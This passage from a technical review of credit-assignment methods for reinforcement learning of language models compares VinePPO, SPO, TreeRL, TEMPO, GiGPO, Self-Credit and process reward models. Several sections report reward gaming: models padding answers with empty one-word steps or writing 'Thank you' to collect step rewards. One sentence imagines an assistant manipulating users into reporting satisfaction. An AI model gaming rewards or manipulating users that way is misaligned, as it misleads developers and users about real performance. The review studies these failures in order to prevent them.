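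Most changes were therefore between zero and a non-zero value. With four continuations on each side, one changed answer is enough to turn a credit of 0 into +0.25 or −0.25. The gap between 33.8% and 15.1% is 18.7 percentage points, but it falls to 11.7 if the analysis includes only tokens with a non-zero credit in the first run.

Credit estimated for a single token from so few continuations is weak evidence that the token caused a success or failure, regardless of how the software restores the prefix. Ordinary sampling adds even more noise, but Matteson's design mostly excludes this noise by reusing the seeds. If a token has no effect and the model succeeds half the time, two independent estimates with four continuations on each side will disagree 66% of the time about whether the token's credit is positive, negative or zero.

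Averages over many steps are much more reliable than the credit for a single step. Feeding the text back in shifted the average credit by −0.011, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.029 to +0.006, so Matteson found no clear bias. VinePPO's updates combine credits from many steps and responses, so errors that average zero largely cancel. The interval still includes a bias almost as large as a true advantage of 0.03, so feeding the text back in could still distort very small credits.

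Averaging does not protect methods that first select important tokens and then train only on those. Matteson imitated such a method by selecting tokens with an absolute credit of at least 0.5. Of the tokens selected using either an exact resume or a re-fed prefix, only 68% were selected using both, compared with 84% for two exact resumes.

To confirm the cause, Matteson repeated part of the experiment with software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on how it groups requests. All disagreement disappeared, including between the two exact resumes. The study covers only grade-school problems, one inference program and tokens where the model was uncertain, so the rates may differ elsewhere. It also never compared two runs that both re-fed the text. Matteson develops a tool for saving and restoring model states, but recommends the modified arithmetic, which others built, where it is available.

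### Restoring the world as well as the text

To restart a model partway through a task in an environment such as an online shop, the software must restore the contents of the shopping cart and the open page as well as the text, even if its arithmetic is perfect. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) restore both of these in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, and limit the extra computation by testing only one segment of a successful attempt.

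PROVER uses a language model as a judge to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task and propose a segment that may explain the different outcomes. The model being trained then continues several times from the states just before and just after that segment. If the success rate is higher after the segment, PROVER adds a multiple of the difference to the GRPO advantage of every token the model wrote in it. The judge may waste continuations by choosing an unimportant segment, but it doesn't set the size of the bonus.

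Jung and colleagues tested PROVER in a simulated household, an online shop and a search task. In relative terms, its average score exceeded GRPO's by 9.9% with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 7.1% with a 4-billion-parameter one.

PROVER discards negative estimates, however, which makes its bonuses too high on average. Suppose a segment has no effect, and the model succeeds half the time whether it continues from before or after the segment. With four continuations from each point, chance alone would produce a positive difference 36% of the time, and the average rewarded difference, counting discarded estimates as zero, would be 0.14. With 16 continuations from each, it would still be about 0.07.

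## Training experiments with branching and segmented answers

Some methods, unlike VinePPO, also train on the continuations that branch from a shared opening. Ordinary GRPO groups already contain a few such branches because responses to the same question often start with the same words.

### Step-level credit in an ordinary group

In the invented group for 17 × 6, three responses open with "10 × 6 = 60" and receive credits of +1, −1 and +1. The same token after the same prefix has the same gradient, so giving each copy the average credit, +1/3, would produce the same update.

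Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove this for any group. For a given token, let $S$ be the set of responses that are identical up to and including it, and let $\bar r_S$ be their mean reward. Their theorem is that GRPO's update equals the update from giving that token the credit

$$\frac{\bar r_S - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

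Here $\bar r_S$ estimates the value of the prefix, using the group's own responses as continuations. A process reward model scores individual reasoning steps, hence the title. The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight, regardless of response length, and that training uses each batch for only one update.

The theorem redescribes the existing update, so it doesn't make GRPO less noisy. The implicit credit also compares a prefix with the whole group rather than with the prefix just before it, so a useless token after a good opening shares the opening's positive credit. Once a response has diverged from all the others, its remaining tokens get uniform credit.

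To see how often responses share prefixes, Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. They found step-level structure in 99.8% of groups of six responses and in every group of 36. The bar was low, since a group counted if two of its responses shared a prefix even one token longer than the whole group's. The proportion of tokens inside shared prefixes grew as validation accuracy leveled off, probably because the responses had become less varied.

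Sullivan and Koller also see it as a flaw that GRPO counts a prefix shared by $k$ responses $k$ times. In their example, three responses share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while three others earn 0.5 each. The responses with the shared opening average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO penalizes the opening three times, even though the best response starts with it. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share it.

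This is probably not a flaw in the credit. If the current model does worse than average after that opening, the opening's true advantage is negative, and exact credit would discourage it too. Counting a prefix $k$ times is also part of what makes uniform credit correct on average. Suppose ten responses share a good prefix, nine continue with "Therefore" and one with "So", and both words have an average credit of +0.3 because the choice doesn't matter. If the model gives "Therefore" a probability of 90%, GRPO's upward and downward pushes on the raw score of "Therefore" cancel, since 9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.3 × 0.9. After λ-GRPO's division, the pushes are 0.03 up and 0.27 down, so training moves the model toward "So". λ-GRPO thus favors rarer words after good prefixes.

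Keeping responses varied may still help. Sullivan and Koller trained a Qwen and a Llama model, each with and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across five benchmarks. The largest gap in average accuracy was for Qwen without the penalty, where λ-GRPO scored 55.8% and GRPO scored 48.4%, lower than the model had scored before training. With the penalty, λ-GRPO scored 57.4% on Qwen against GRPO's 53.9%, but did slightly worse than GRPO on Llama.

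### A tree with four leaves

Developers can create more overlap by branching on purpose. Suppose the model writes two openings, A and B, and finishes each twice. Both endings of A are correct, but only one ending of B is. Averaging the rewards of the endings gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.5, and averaging those two values gives the prompt a value of 0.75. Each segment's credit is its value minus the value of the point it branched from.

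| Response | Reward | Credit for opening | Credit for ending | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| A, second ending | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| B, first ending | 1 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| B, second ending | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The opening of the failed response gets −0.25 instead of −0.75 because the other ending to that opening succeeded. A's endings get no credit because they did equally well. In each row, the two segment credits add up to the uniform credit.

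Some methods compare a segment with the average of its siblings, the segments that branch from the same point. If that average includes the segment itself and weights every sibling equally, this is the same as comparing the segment with its parent. Including the segment's own result shrinks the expected update, as it does with GRPO's group mean. The update is half its proper size with two siblings and five-sixths with six.

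Branching also requires generating less text. If each opening is half a response long, the four responses together require as much generated text as three separate ones.

### Segment Policy Optimization

*Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cuts responses into segments that need not match reasoning steps. The chain version of SPO, for short answers, estimates the chance of success at each boundary from nine continuations, as VinePPO does, but chooses the boundaries differently. It treats any token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9 as a cutpoint, a place where the response could plausibly have gone another way. Each segment contains five cutpoints. The chance of success hardly changes across a line in which the model gave every token a probability near 1, so estimating it at both ends would waste continuations.

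SPO also applies a mask, so that only the cutpoints in a segment receive its credit. The mask turns out to matter a great deal. Guo and colleagues trained the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath on GSM8K, with these results:

| Method | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO, chain version | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment credit therefore added 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. Unlike GRPO, SPO also generated continuations. VinePPO scored 53.4% on the same task. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath on MATH, SPO roughly matched VinePPO while estimating values at far fewer positions in each response.

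Every token in a segment gets the same advantage, even if some helped and others hurt. Suppose a good idea raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, and a slip brings it back down to 50% before the segment ends. The segment's advantage is zero, so on average neither the idea nor the slip gets any credit in that response. Other responses will contain one without the other, so averaging eventually separates them. Shorter segments separate them with fewer samples, but require estimating the value at more boundaries.

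In tests on GSM8K, segments with two cutpoints each worked slightly better than segments with five, and much better than segments with 100, which Guo and colleagues treat as close to a single credit for the whole response. A few cuts therefore gave most of the benefit, at least on short answers. Dividing responses by cutpoints also worked better than dividing them at line breaks or after a fixed number of tokens.

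For long reasoning, SPO has a tree version that trains on the continuations. The model writes six segments from the prompt, six more from the end of each, and six endings from each of those, giving 216 responses per question. Segments in the first two layers are each 600 tokens long. If every response ran to 2,000 tokens, the model would generate less than half as many tokens for the tree as for 216 separate responses.

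Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MATH, first with a limit of about 2,000 tokens and then with 4,000. They tested it on 500 MATH problems under three limits:

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO, tree version |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| about 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| about 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

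SPO's lead over GRPO falls from 11.6 points to 0.8 when the model has enough tokens to finish, so SPO mostly taught it to reach answers in fewer tokens. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of segment credit, because SPO used the mask and GRPO did not. On GSM8K, the mask alone improved GRPO by nearly 8 points.

### TreeRL and the number of responses

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) branches responses at tokens where the model is uncertain what to write next. For each question, the model writes six responses, then writes two new endings from each of two such points in every response. This produces 30 responses with about 12% more generated text than 16 independent ones.

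TreeRL credits a segment with its value minus the prompt's value, plus the change in value from its parent. The first term is the kind of credit that GRPO already gives to shared prefixes. TreeRL then divides the sum by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of responses that contain the segment. A shared segment therefore has a total weight of $\sqrt{n}$, compared with $n$ in GRPO and 1 in λ-GRPO.

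A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with TreeRL averaged 44.5% on six mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 41.6% when trained on 16 independent responses. The gain was 2.1 points for a 9-billion-parameter GLM model and 1.3 points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

The extra responses may explain most of this gain. When Hou and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on only 16 of the 30 tree responses, the average fell by 3.2 points, to about the level of independent sampling. Finer credit also contributed, since leaving out the comparison with the parent lowered the score by 1.3 points. Generating the trees took about twice as long as generating the same amount of text as independent responses, because the software has to finish one round of text before it can branch from it.

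### How branching changes the sample

Responses in a tree are correlated, so they provide less information about early choices than the same number of independent responses. In the earlier example, the model picks method A or B with equal probability, and A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%. Four independent responses estimate the overall success rate with a variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625. In a tree with two openings that each pick a method and two endings per opening, the variance is 0.09/2 + 0.16/4 = 0.085, about what three independent responses would give. Half the time, both openings pick the same method, and any difference between their success rates is due to chance.

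The effect is much larger in SPO's tree. If the first segment determines the method and the last segment determines everything else, the 216 responses estimate the overall success rate about as well as 16 independent ones. But the tree uses 36 responses to estimate the value of each of its six first segments, so those estimates are precise.

Branch points also change which prefixes the model trains on. In independent responses, a prefix appears as often as the model would write it. If the software branches ten times after one prefix and once after another, text following the first appears ten times as often. Training can offset this by giving each of the ten branches less weight.

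Choosing branch points after seeing results can bias the values too. Suppose the model succeeds half the time from some prefix, and the software samples a second ending only if the first fails. The average reward is 1 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.25, and 0 with probability 0.25. Its expected value is 0.625, although the prefix's true value is 0.5.

*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) chooses branch points from observed outcomes, and acknowledges that this violates its lemma's condition that the choice depend only on the prefix. When each action determines the next state, as in text generation, the method also scores a prefix by its best branch instead of the average. If each branch succeeds half the time, at least one of four succeeds 94% of the time, so adding branches is enough to raise a prefix's score.

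### TEMPO

A method can avoid choosing branch points by using those that occur naturally in an ordinary group. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, do this with TEMPO, which estimates the value of a prefix as the mean reward of the responses that share it and adds the change in value to GRPO's credit:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

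The extra term is zero except where responses split. In the 17 × 6 group, the estimated value falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when response D writes the mistaken "48", then rises to 1 when it writes "no". TEMPO therefore gives "48" a credit of +0.67 and "no" a credit of +2, while GRPO gives each +1.

TEMPO's adjustments within a response always add up to the response's reward minus the group mean, which is the amount GRPO gives each token before dividing by the standard deviation. In a response of several hundred tokens, the total change is therefore small, and TEMPO concentrates it on the few tokens where responses diverge.

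The reported gains are large for such a small change. Tran and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on MATH and on medical exam questions, sampling six responses per question in each of ten passes. On MATH, TEMPO scored 87.0% against GRPO's 82.4% with the smaller model and 91.0% against 87.6% with the larger one. On the medical questions, TEMPO led by about 3 points with both models. With the larger model, it reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times as fast on MATH and 1.6 times as fast on the medical questions.

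A separate test with the smaller model on MATH, using groups of 3, 5, 7 and 9 responses, found gains of only about 0.5 to 2 points. The 4.6-point gain with six responses is above that range, so the benefit may be closer to the smaller figures. Tran and colleagues also found that questions whose responses branched more at the start improved faster. But they didn't vary the branching experimentally, and those questions may differ in other ways.

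### GiGPO compares actions from the same state

Long responses may share little more than an opening, but separate attempts at a multi-turn task can reach the same state. For example, two attempts in an online shop may reach the same product page by different routes, then one buys the product and the other goes back. GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) groups actions taken from the same state, compares the rewards that followed, and adds a normalized difference to the ordinary GRPO advantage, without needing extra attempts.

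GiGPO discounts later rewards, so it favors shorter routes as well as more reliable ones. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, success two steps later counts as 0.90 and success ten steps later as 0.60.

An agent can reach the same page in two attempts with different information. In one attempt, it may buy the product because it noted earlier that the product meets the customer's needs, while in the other it never checked. The comparison would then credit the purchase with a success that depended on the earlier check. Zhang points out that matching states identifies an action's effect only if, given the state, the choice of action is unrelated to how well each action would have worked.

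Zhang also proves that text logs alone can leave even the sign of an action's credit undetermined. Suppose a hidden fact decides which of two actions the agent takes, and every recorded attempt succeeds. The logs would look the same whichever action is better on average. Single tokens in a plain response don't have this problem, because the prefix is the whole state and the software draws the next token at random.

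### Self-Credit adjusts credit within a group

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, matches actions by what they find instead of by the states they start from. During a long search task, the model periodically replaces its history with a summary and cites a few turns as decisive. Self-Credit then looks for similar cited turns in other attempts at the same question. Two searches match if the documents they return overlap enough, and two page openings match if they open the same document.

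Each cited turn's GRPO advantage gets a multiplier, which depends on the outcomes of the attempts that cite a matching turn:

| Cited turn | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| In a success, with matches in at least two successes and no failures | 2.5 |
| In a success, with matches in both successes and failures | 1 |
| In any other success | 1.5 |
| In a failure, with matches in at least two failures and no successes | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
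| In any other failure | 1 |

The match counts include the attempt itself. Turns the model doesn't cite keep their ordinary advantage, but summaries and final answers in successful attempts automatically count as cited.

Like other weights that depend on the outcome, these multipliers can reward useless actions. If the model gets a question right half the time and the baseline is 0.5, citing a useless search that matches nothing in the other attempts earns that search an average credit of +0.125. If two attempts cite the same useless search, both will succeed by chance a quarter of the time, and when they do, Self-Credit applies its largest boost.

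Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, and on two sets of web research tasks, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch. They trained Qwen models for BrowseComp-Plus and a Gemma model for the other two, and averaged results over three runs. SUPO is the closest comparison because it also uses summaries but keeps uniform credit.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 32B model | BrowseComp-Plus, 8B model | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch |
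|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% | 34.3% | 11.3% |
| GiGPO | 38.2% | 26.1% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| SUPO | 36.9% | 32.1% | 27.2% | 6.3% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% | 39.2% | 16.7% |

GiGPO's results were mixed, perhaps because exact situations rarely recur in open-ended search. Self-Credit beat SUPO by 8.5 to 12 points. The BrowseComp-Plus test has only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points. Still, Self-Credit's consistent lead is fairly good evidence that the adjustments helped.

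The gains depended on the details of the rules. Without the extra penalty for repeated failures, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 34.9% for the larger model and 26.5% for the smaller one, both below SUPO. The smaller model searched excessively and often failed to commit to an answer, which would make sense if the boosts for success were rewarding useless searches. When the cited turns were picked at random instead of by the model, accuracy was 38.6% and 32.5%, only slightly better than SUPO, so the model's choice of turns seems to carry useful information.

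Self-Credit also assumes that each turn contributes independently to the outcome, which Yin and colleagues call an approximation. For instance, opening the right page depends on the search that found it, but if the model cites only the page opening, the search gets no extra credit.

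## Training experiments with rewards for individual reasoning steps

Methods that use continuations or branches estimate a step's value from its results, but they require generating extra text in every round of training. A process reward model is a second network that reads a partial response and scores its latest reasoning step. Once trained, it can score a new response in one pass. Its scores can also reflect information that final answers lack, such as a person's judgment that a step is wrong.

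Uniform credit gives many reasoning steps the wrong credit. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the steps in answers to 500 MATH problems without telling it which answers were right. It judged 6.6% of the steps in correct answers to be wrong and 51.5% of the steps in wrong answers to be right.

Developers have mostly used step scorers for reranking, in which the model writes many answers and the scorer picks one. If the scorer overrates a step, it may pick a worse answer, but the model doesn't change. Training the model on these scores makes overrated steps more common, and the scorer soon has to rate text unlike its own training data.

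### Where the step labels come from

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had human annotators compare a model's answer to a GSM8K problem with a reference solution and mark the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and all later ones as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 answers, and the researchers trained a language model to predict the label after each step.

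In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a larger set of human step labels that later projects have reused. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes such labels as high-quality but slow and expensive to collect, especially in mathematics, where annotators need expertise.

Math-Shepherd, by Wang and colleagues, replaced the annotators with Monte Carlo estimates from continuations. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, followed this approach with eight continuations per step, and labeled a step correct if at least one reached the right answer. This label indicates whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is right. If a bad step cuts the chance of success from 80% to 30%, it will still be labeled correct 94% of the time. On a hard problem where the model succeeds 2% of the time after a sound step, that step will be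 labeled incorrect 85% of the time.

PRIME, by Cui and colleagues, needs no step labels at all. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score of a whole response $y$ is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, this score splits into one score per token. The running total up to token $t$ has a useful interpretation:

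$$\sum_{i \le t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[ e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid s_{t+1} \right].$$

The right side averages over all the ways the reference model might finish the response, with extra weight on high-scoring endings. The two sides are equal because the probabilities that $\pi_\phi$ gives to all possible endings add up to 1. So if $r$ predicts correctness well, a token's score measures how much that token improves or worsens the response's likely outcome.

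PRIME keeps updating this scorer during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the scorer learns from the outcomes of the same responses that train the main model, after PRIME discards prompts whose responses all succeeded or all failed. The scorer therefore uses no more information about the task than uniform credit does. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the original method brought no further improvement.

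### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared training on outcomes with training on reasoning, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. They counted final-answer errors, where the final number is wrong, and reasoning errors, where the final number is right but at least one step is wrong. Human annotators identified the reasoning errors by reading 200 answers with correct final numbers from each model.

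The model wrote 96 answers to each test question, and a majority vote, an outcome scorer, or a step scorer selected one. The outcome scorer learned only from final answers, and the step scorer learned from the human labels.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
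| Outcomes only | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained on outcomes alone got nearly as many answers right as models that had imitated worked solutions, but their correct answers contained far more bad reasoning. In one example, the model reached the right total after writing that there are "2 days in a day".

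Uesato and colleagues conclude that sound reasoning requires feedback on the process or a scorer that approximates it. The outcome scorer apparently did approximate it, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcomes it had trained on only 77%. Detecting a bad step may be easier for a network than working out the answer.

In the last two rows, the scorers also guided training. With the step scorer, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score, continued from there, and later learned to imitate the results. With the outcome scorer, it kept the best of 96 whole answers. Human step labels brought no advantage over outcome labels here. The reasoning-error rates are too noisy to separate the two, since each could be anywhere from near zero to about 7%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to object. When the model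 gave a single answer with no reranking, training with the outcome scorer led to fewer final-answer errors (31.2% compared with 34.4%).

Grade-school arithmetic may be a favorable case for outcome labels, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect step-level and outcome feedback to differ more where bad behavior can produce a good result, such as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting satisfaction.

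### Correct, promising, or making progress

A step score can measure whether the step is correct, how likely success is after it, or how much the step changed that likelihood. Human labels mostly measure correctness and Math-Shepherd's labels measure promise. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for measuring the change, which they call progress. The three can disagree, as in these invented cases:

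| Step | Correct? | Success before | Success after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question after a strong opening | Yes | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Finds a good idea after a weak opening | Yes | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Makes a slip that the model nearly always catches | No | 80% | 79% | −1 point |

A correctness score can't distinguish the good idea from the repeated question. Some labeling schemes try to fix this. *VersaPRM* (2025), for example, has a separate middle label for correct but redundant steps, including encouragement such as "Good job!". A promise score is worse because it ranks the repeated question above the good idea, based on what came before.

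Progress is the step's advantage, so it is the natural measure of credit. Rewarding promise instead gives the same average update when training compares only steps from the same prefix. The two scores have different effects when a search compares steps from different prefixes, or when training adds up the scores of later steps.

### How padding can pay

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with all the reward that follows it. If every step earns a positive score, a longer response earns more total reward.

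In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH earned 5 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point for each step. The model learned to write a short plan and then a long run of one-word steps. In one response, the steps "ready" and "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13. At 0.12 each, 42 such steps earn more than the 5 points for a correct answer, and this response collected 146.42 points in total.

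Accuracy fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions, while training on correctness alone raised it to 30.6%. The scorer had rated the empty steps fairly low, but any score above zero was enough to cause the failure. Gao and colleagues also found that neither a fixed penalty per step nor dividing by length reliably made padded solutions score below sound ones.

### Step rewards that cancel out

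Rewarding differences in score prevents padding. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the prefix and give each step the reward $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Over a response that ends in $s_{\text{end}}$, the total is

$$R + \sum_t \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = R + \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(x).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished response, the total reward is $R - \Phi(x)$. The subtracted term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward. This is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analyzed in 1999. A step that raises the scorer's rating gains reward at first, but the rest of the response cancels that gain.

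Without the condition on finished responses, $\Phi$ could stay high for answers that merely look good. The total reward would then include a bonus for looking good, which may change the best policy.

This kind of shaping also leaves the average update unchanged. The reward from step $t$ onward is $R - \Phi(s_t)$, so $\Phi$ acts as a baseline. The step rewards can reduce noise, but they can't change which steps training favors on average, even if the scores contain information that the outcomes don't.

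Gao and colleagues tried a related correction called Delta, which subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The sum from any step onward then reduces to that step's own score plus the reward for the final answer. Delta isn't exact shaping, because the total still includes the first step's score, so a model could gain up to 1 point from a high-scoring first step. A second correction, Clip, gives most steps zero reward and low-scoring steps a negative reward, so extra steps can never increase the total.

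Together, the two corrections raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 31.4%, compared with 30.6% from rewarding correctness alone. They helped in nearly all the comparisons across six models, usually by a small amount. Gao and colleagues used PPO with a critic in every run, so none of the runs used uniform credit.

### Progress under a different policy

Setlur and colleagues wanted step rewards that would change what the model learns. They credit a step with

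$$Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is now a whole step and $\pi$ is the model in training. The *prover* $\mu$ is a policy that tries to finish the response from the same points, and $\alpha$ sets how much its progress counts. A second network learns to predict $A^{\mu}$ from the prover's continuations.

If the prover is the model itself, the extra term is the advantage that outcome training already uses on average, so adding it only makes the expected update larger. Setlur and colleagues infer that VinePPO, which estimates the model's own advantages, should gain much less than their method. Their inference doesn't account for the noise that VinePPO was meant to reduce.

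A different prover can detect progress that the model can't yet exploit. Suppose a good step raises the model's chance of success from 5% to 10%. A simple way to make a stronger prover is to let the model try $K$ times and count a success if any attempt works:

| Prover | Success before the step | Success after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Best of 4 attempts | 19% | 34% | 16 points |
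| Best of 100 attempts | 99.4% | nearly 100% | 0.6 points |

The prover with 100 attempts succeeds from almost anywhere, so its success rate doesn't distinguish good steps from useless ones. A very weak prover has the opposite problem because it fails from almost anywhere. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, instead of by how much the step changed that chance. The models learned only to rephrase the question, which makes sense because the strong prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing.

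The formula credits each step only with its own progress. If training instead added up the prover's progress over all later steps, the sum would be $R - V^{\mu}(s_t)$, and the choice of prover would again make no difference on average.

Without that neutrality, the reward can favor a method that works worse for the model. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time with one method and 60% with another, while the prover succeeds 20% of the time with the first and 80% with the second. With $\alpha = 1$, the second method gets 0.3 more credit. Setlur and colleagues therefore require that the prover not disagree too strongly with the model about which steps are good.

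Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and reached the outcome-trained models' accuracy about six times as fast. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though they soon became stronger than it during training.

With progress rewards, the 2-billion-parameter model also found correct answers to more problems than with outcome training when allowed up to 128 attempts per problem. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained model did worse than the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, since progress rewards can encourage a good step even in a failed response. However, the sixfold speedup is measured in training iterations and doesn't include generating the continuations needed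 to train the scorer.

### Crediting the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observe that reranking often uses an answer's lowest step score, while training adds the step scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too.

One example is a response with three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of which are wrong. Each step's credit was the sum of the scores from that step onward. The planning steps received credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and every solution step received a negative credit. The model could therefore increase its reward by writing only planning steps and never solving the problem.

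The lowest score in that response was −0.70, at the seventh step. Under a strict minimum, the first seven steps each get −0.70 and the last two get 0. PURE uses a smoothed version that gives low scores most of the weight. Credit is therefore fairly close to uniform up to the worst step, and less fine-grained than the step scores. A model can't raise the minimum by padding its response, but it can by leaving out steps.

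Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests. The last column is for models that received step rewards on every problem and outcome rewards on only a tenth of them.

| Model | Before | Outcome rewards | Step rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
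| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Runs with step rewards needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with outcome rewards alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. A model trained with PRIME from the same starting point as the model in the second row averaged 48.9%, about the same as with outcome rewards, though it came from a separate project.

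The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where combining the rewards beat outcome rewards by 5 points, but most of that came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions. Without AMC23, the lead is 0.6 points, while the other two models keep leads of more than 3 points. Cheng and colleagues also report each run's best saved checkpoint, so their results would not show any later collapse. The scorer learned from human labels, so the gains may come from that extra information as well as from finer credit.

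Training on summed step scores collapsed by step 25, even when some problems had outcome rewards. With the minimum score and no outcome rewards, training collapsed at about step 270. The model's step rewards then rose while its accuracy fell sharply, and it began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so its rating of a harmless remark can't take into account that no solution follows.

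Changing the baseline to the average reward per step caused a different failure. This penalized responses with more steps more heavily, so the model learned to put its whole response into one very long step.

Mixing in outcome rewards prevented these problems in the main runs, but not when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards. In that run, a few long, repetitive responses happened to end in correct answers, and training collapsed within five updates. The scorer had not been trained on such repetition and didn't penalize it.

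### DeepSeek's objections

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, but notes that its failure with them doesn't prove they can't work. DeepSeek found them useful for reranking and guided search, but judged that their benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation.

One difficulty with rewarding individual steps is that general reasoning has no obvious division into them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) supports this with experiments that divided responses by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and scored the parts using a judging model, checks of intermediate values, or entropy. None of these methods helped at any of three model sizes or on either of two datasets. Even a reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra was of little use for logical inference.

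*PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step scorers still focuses on formal reasoning, where a step's correctness can be checked logically. For questions that require searching documents, it trains a scorer to judge whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it.

DeepSeek also doubts that steps can be labeled well enough at scale, since human labeling is slow and automated labels may be poor. Cheng and colleagues' scorer set a new record on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, but its F1 score was only 57.5 out of 100. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that step scorers usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general language models prompted to criticize each step. Some newer scorers therefore generate written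 reasoning before giving a verdict.

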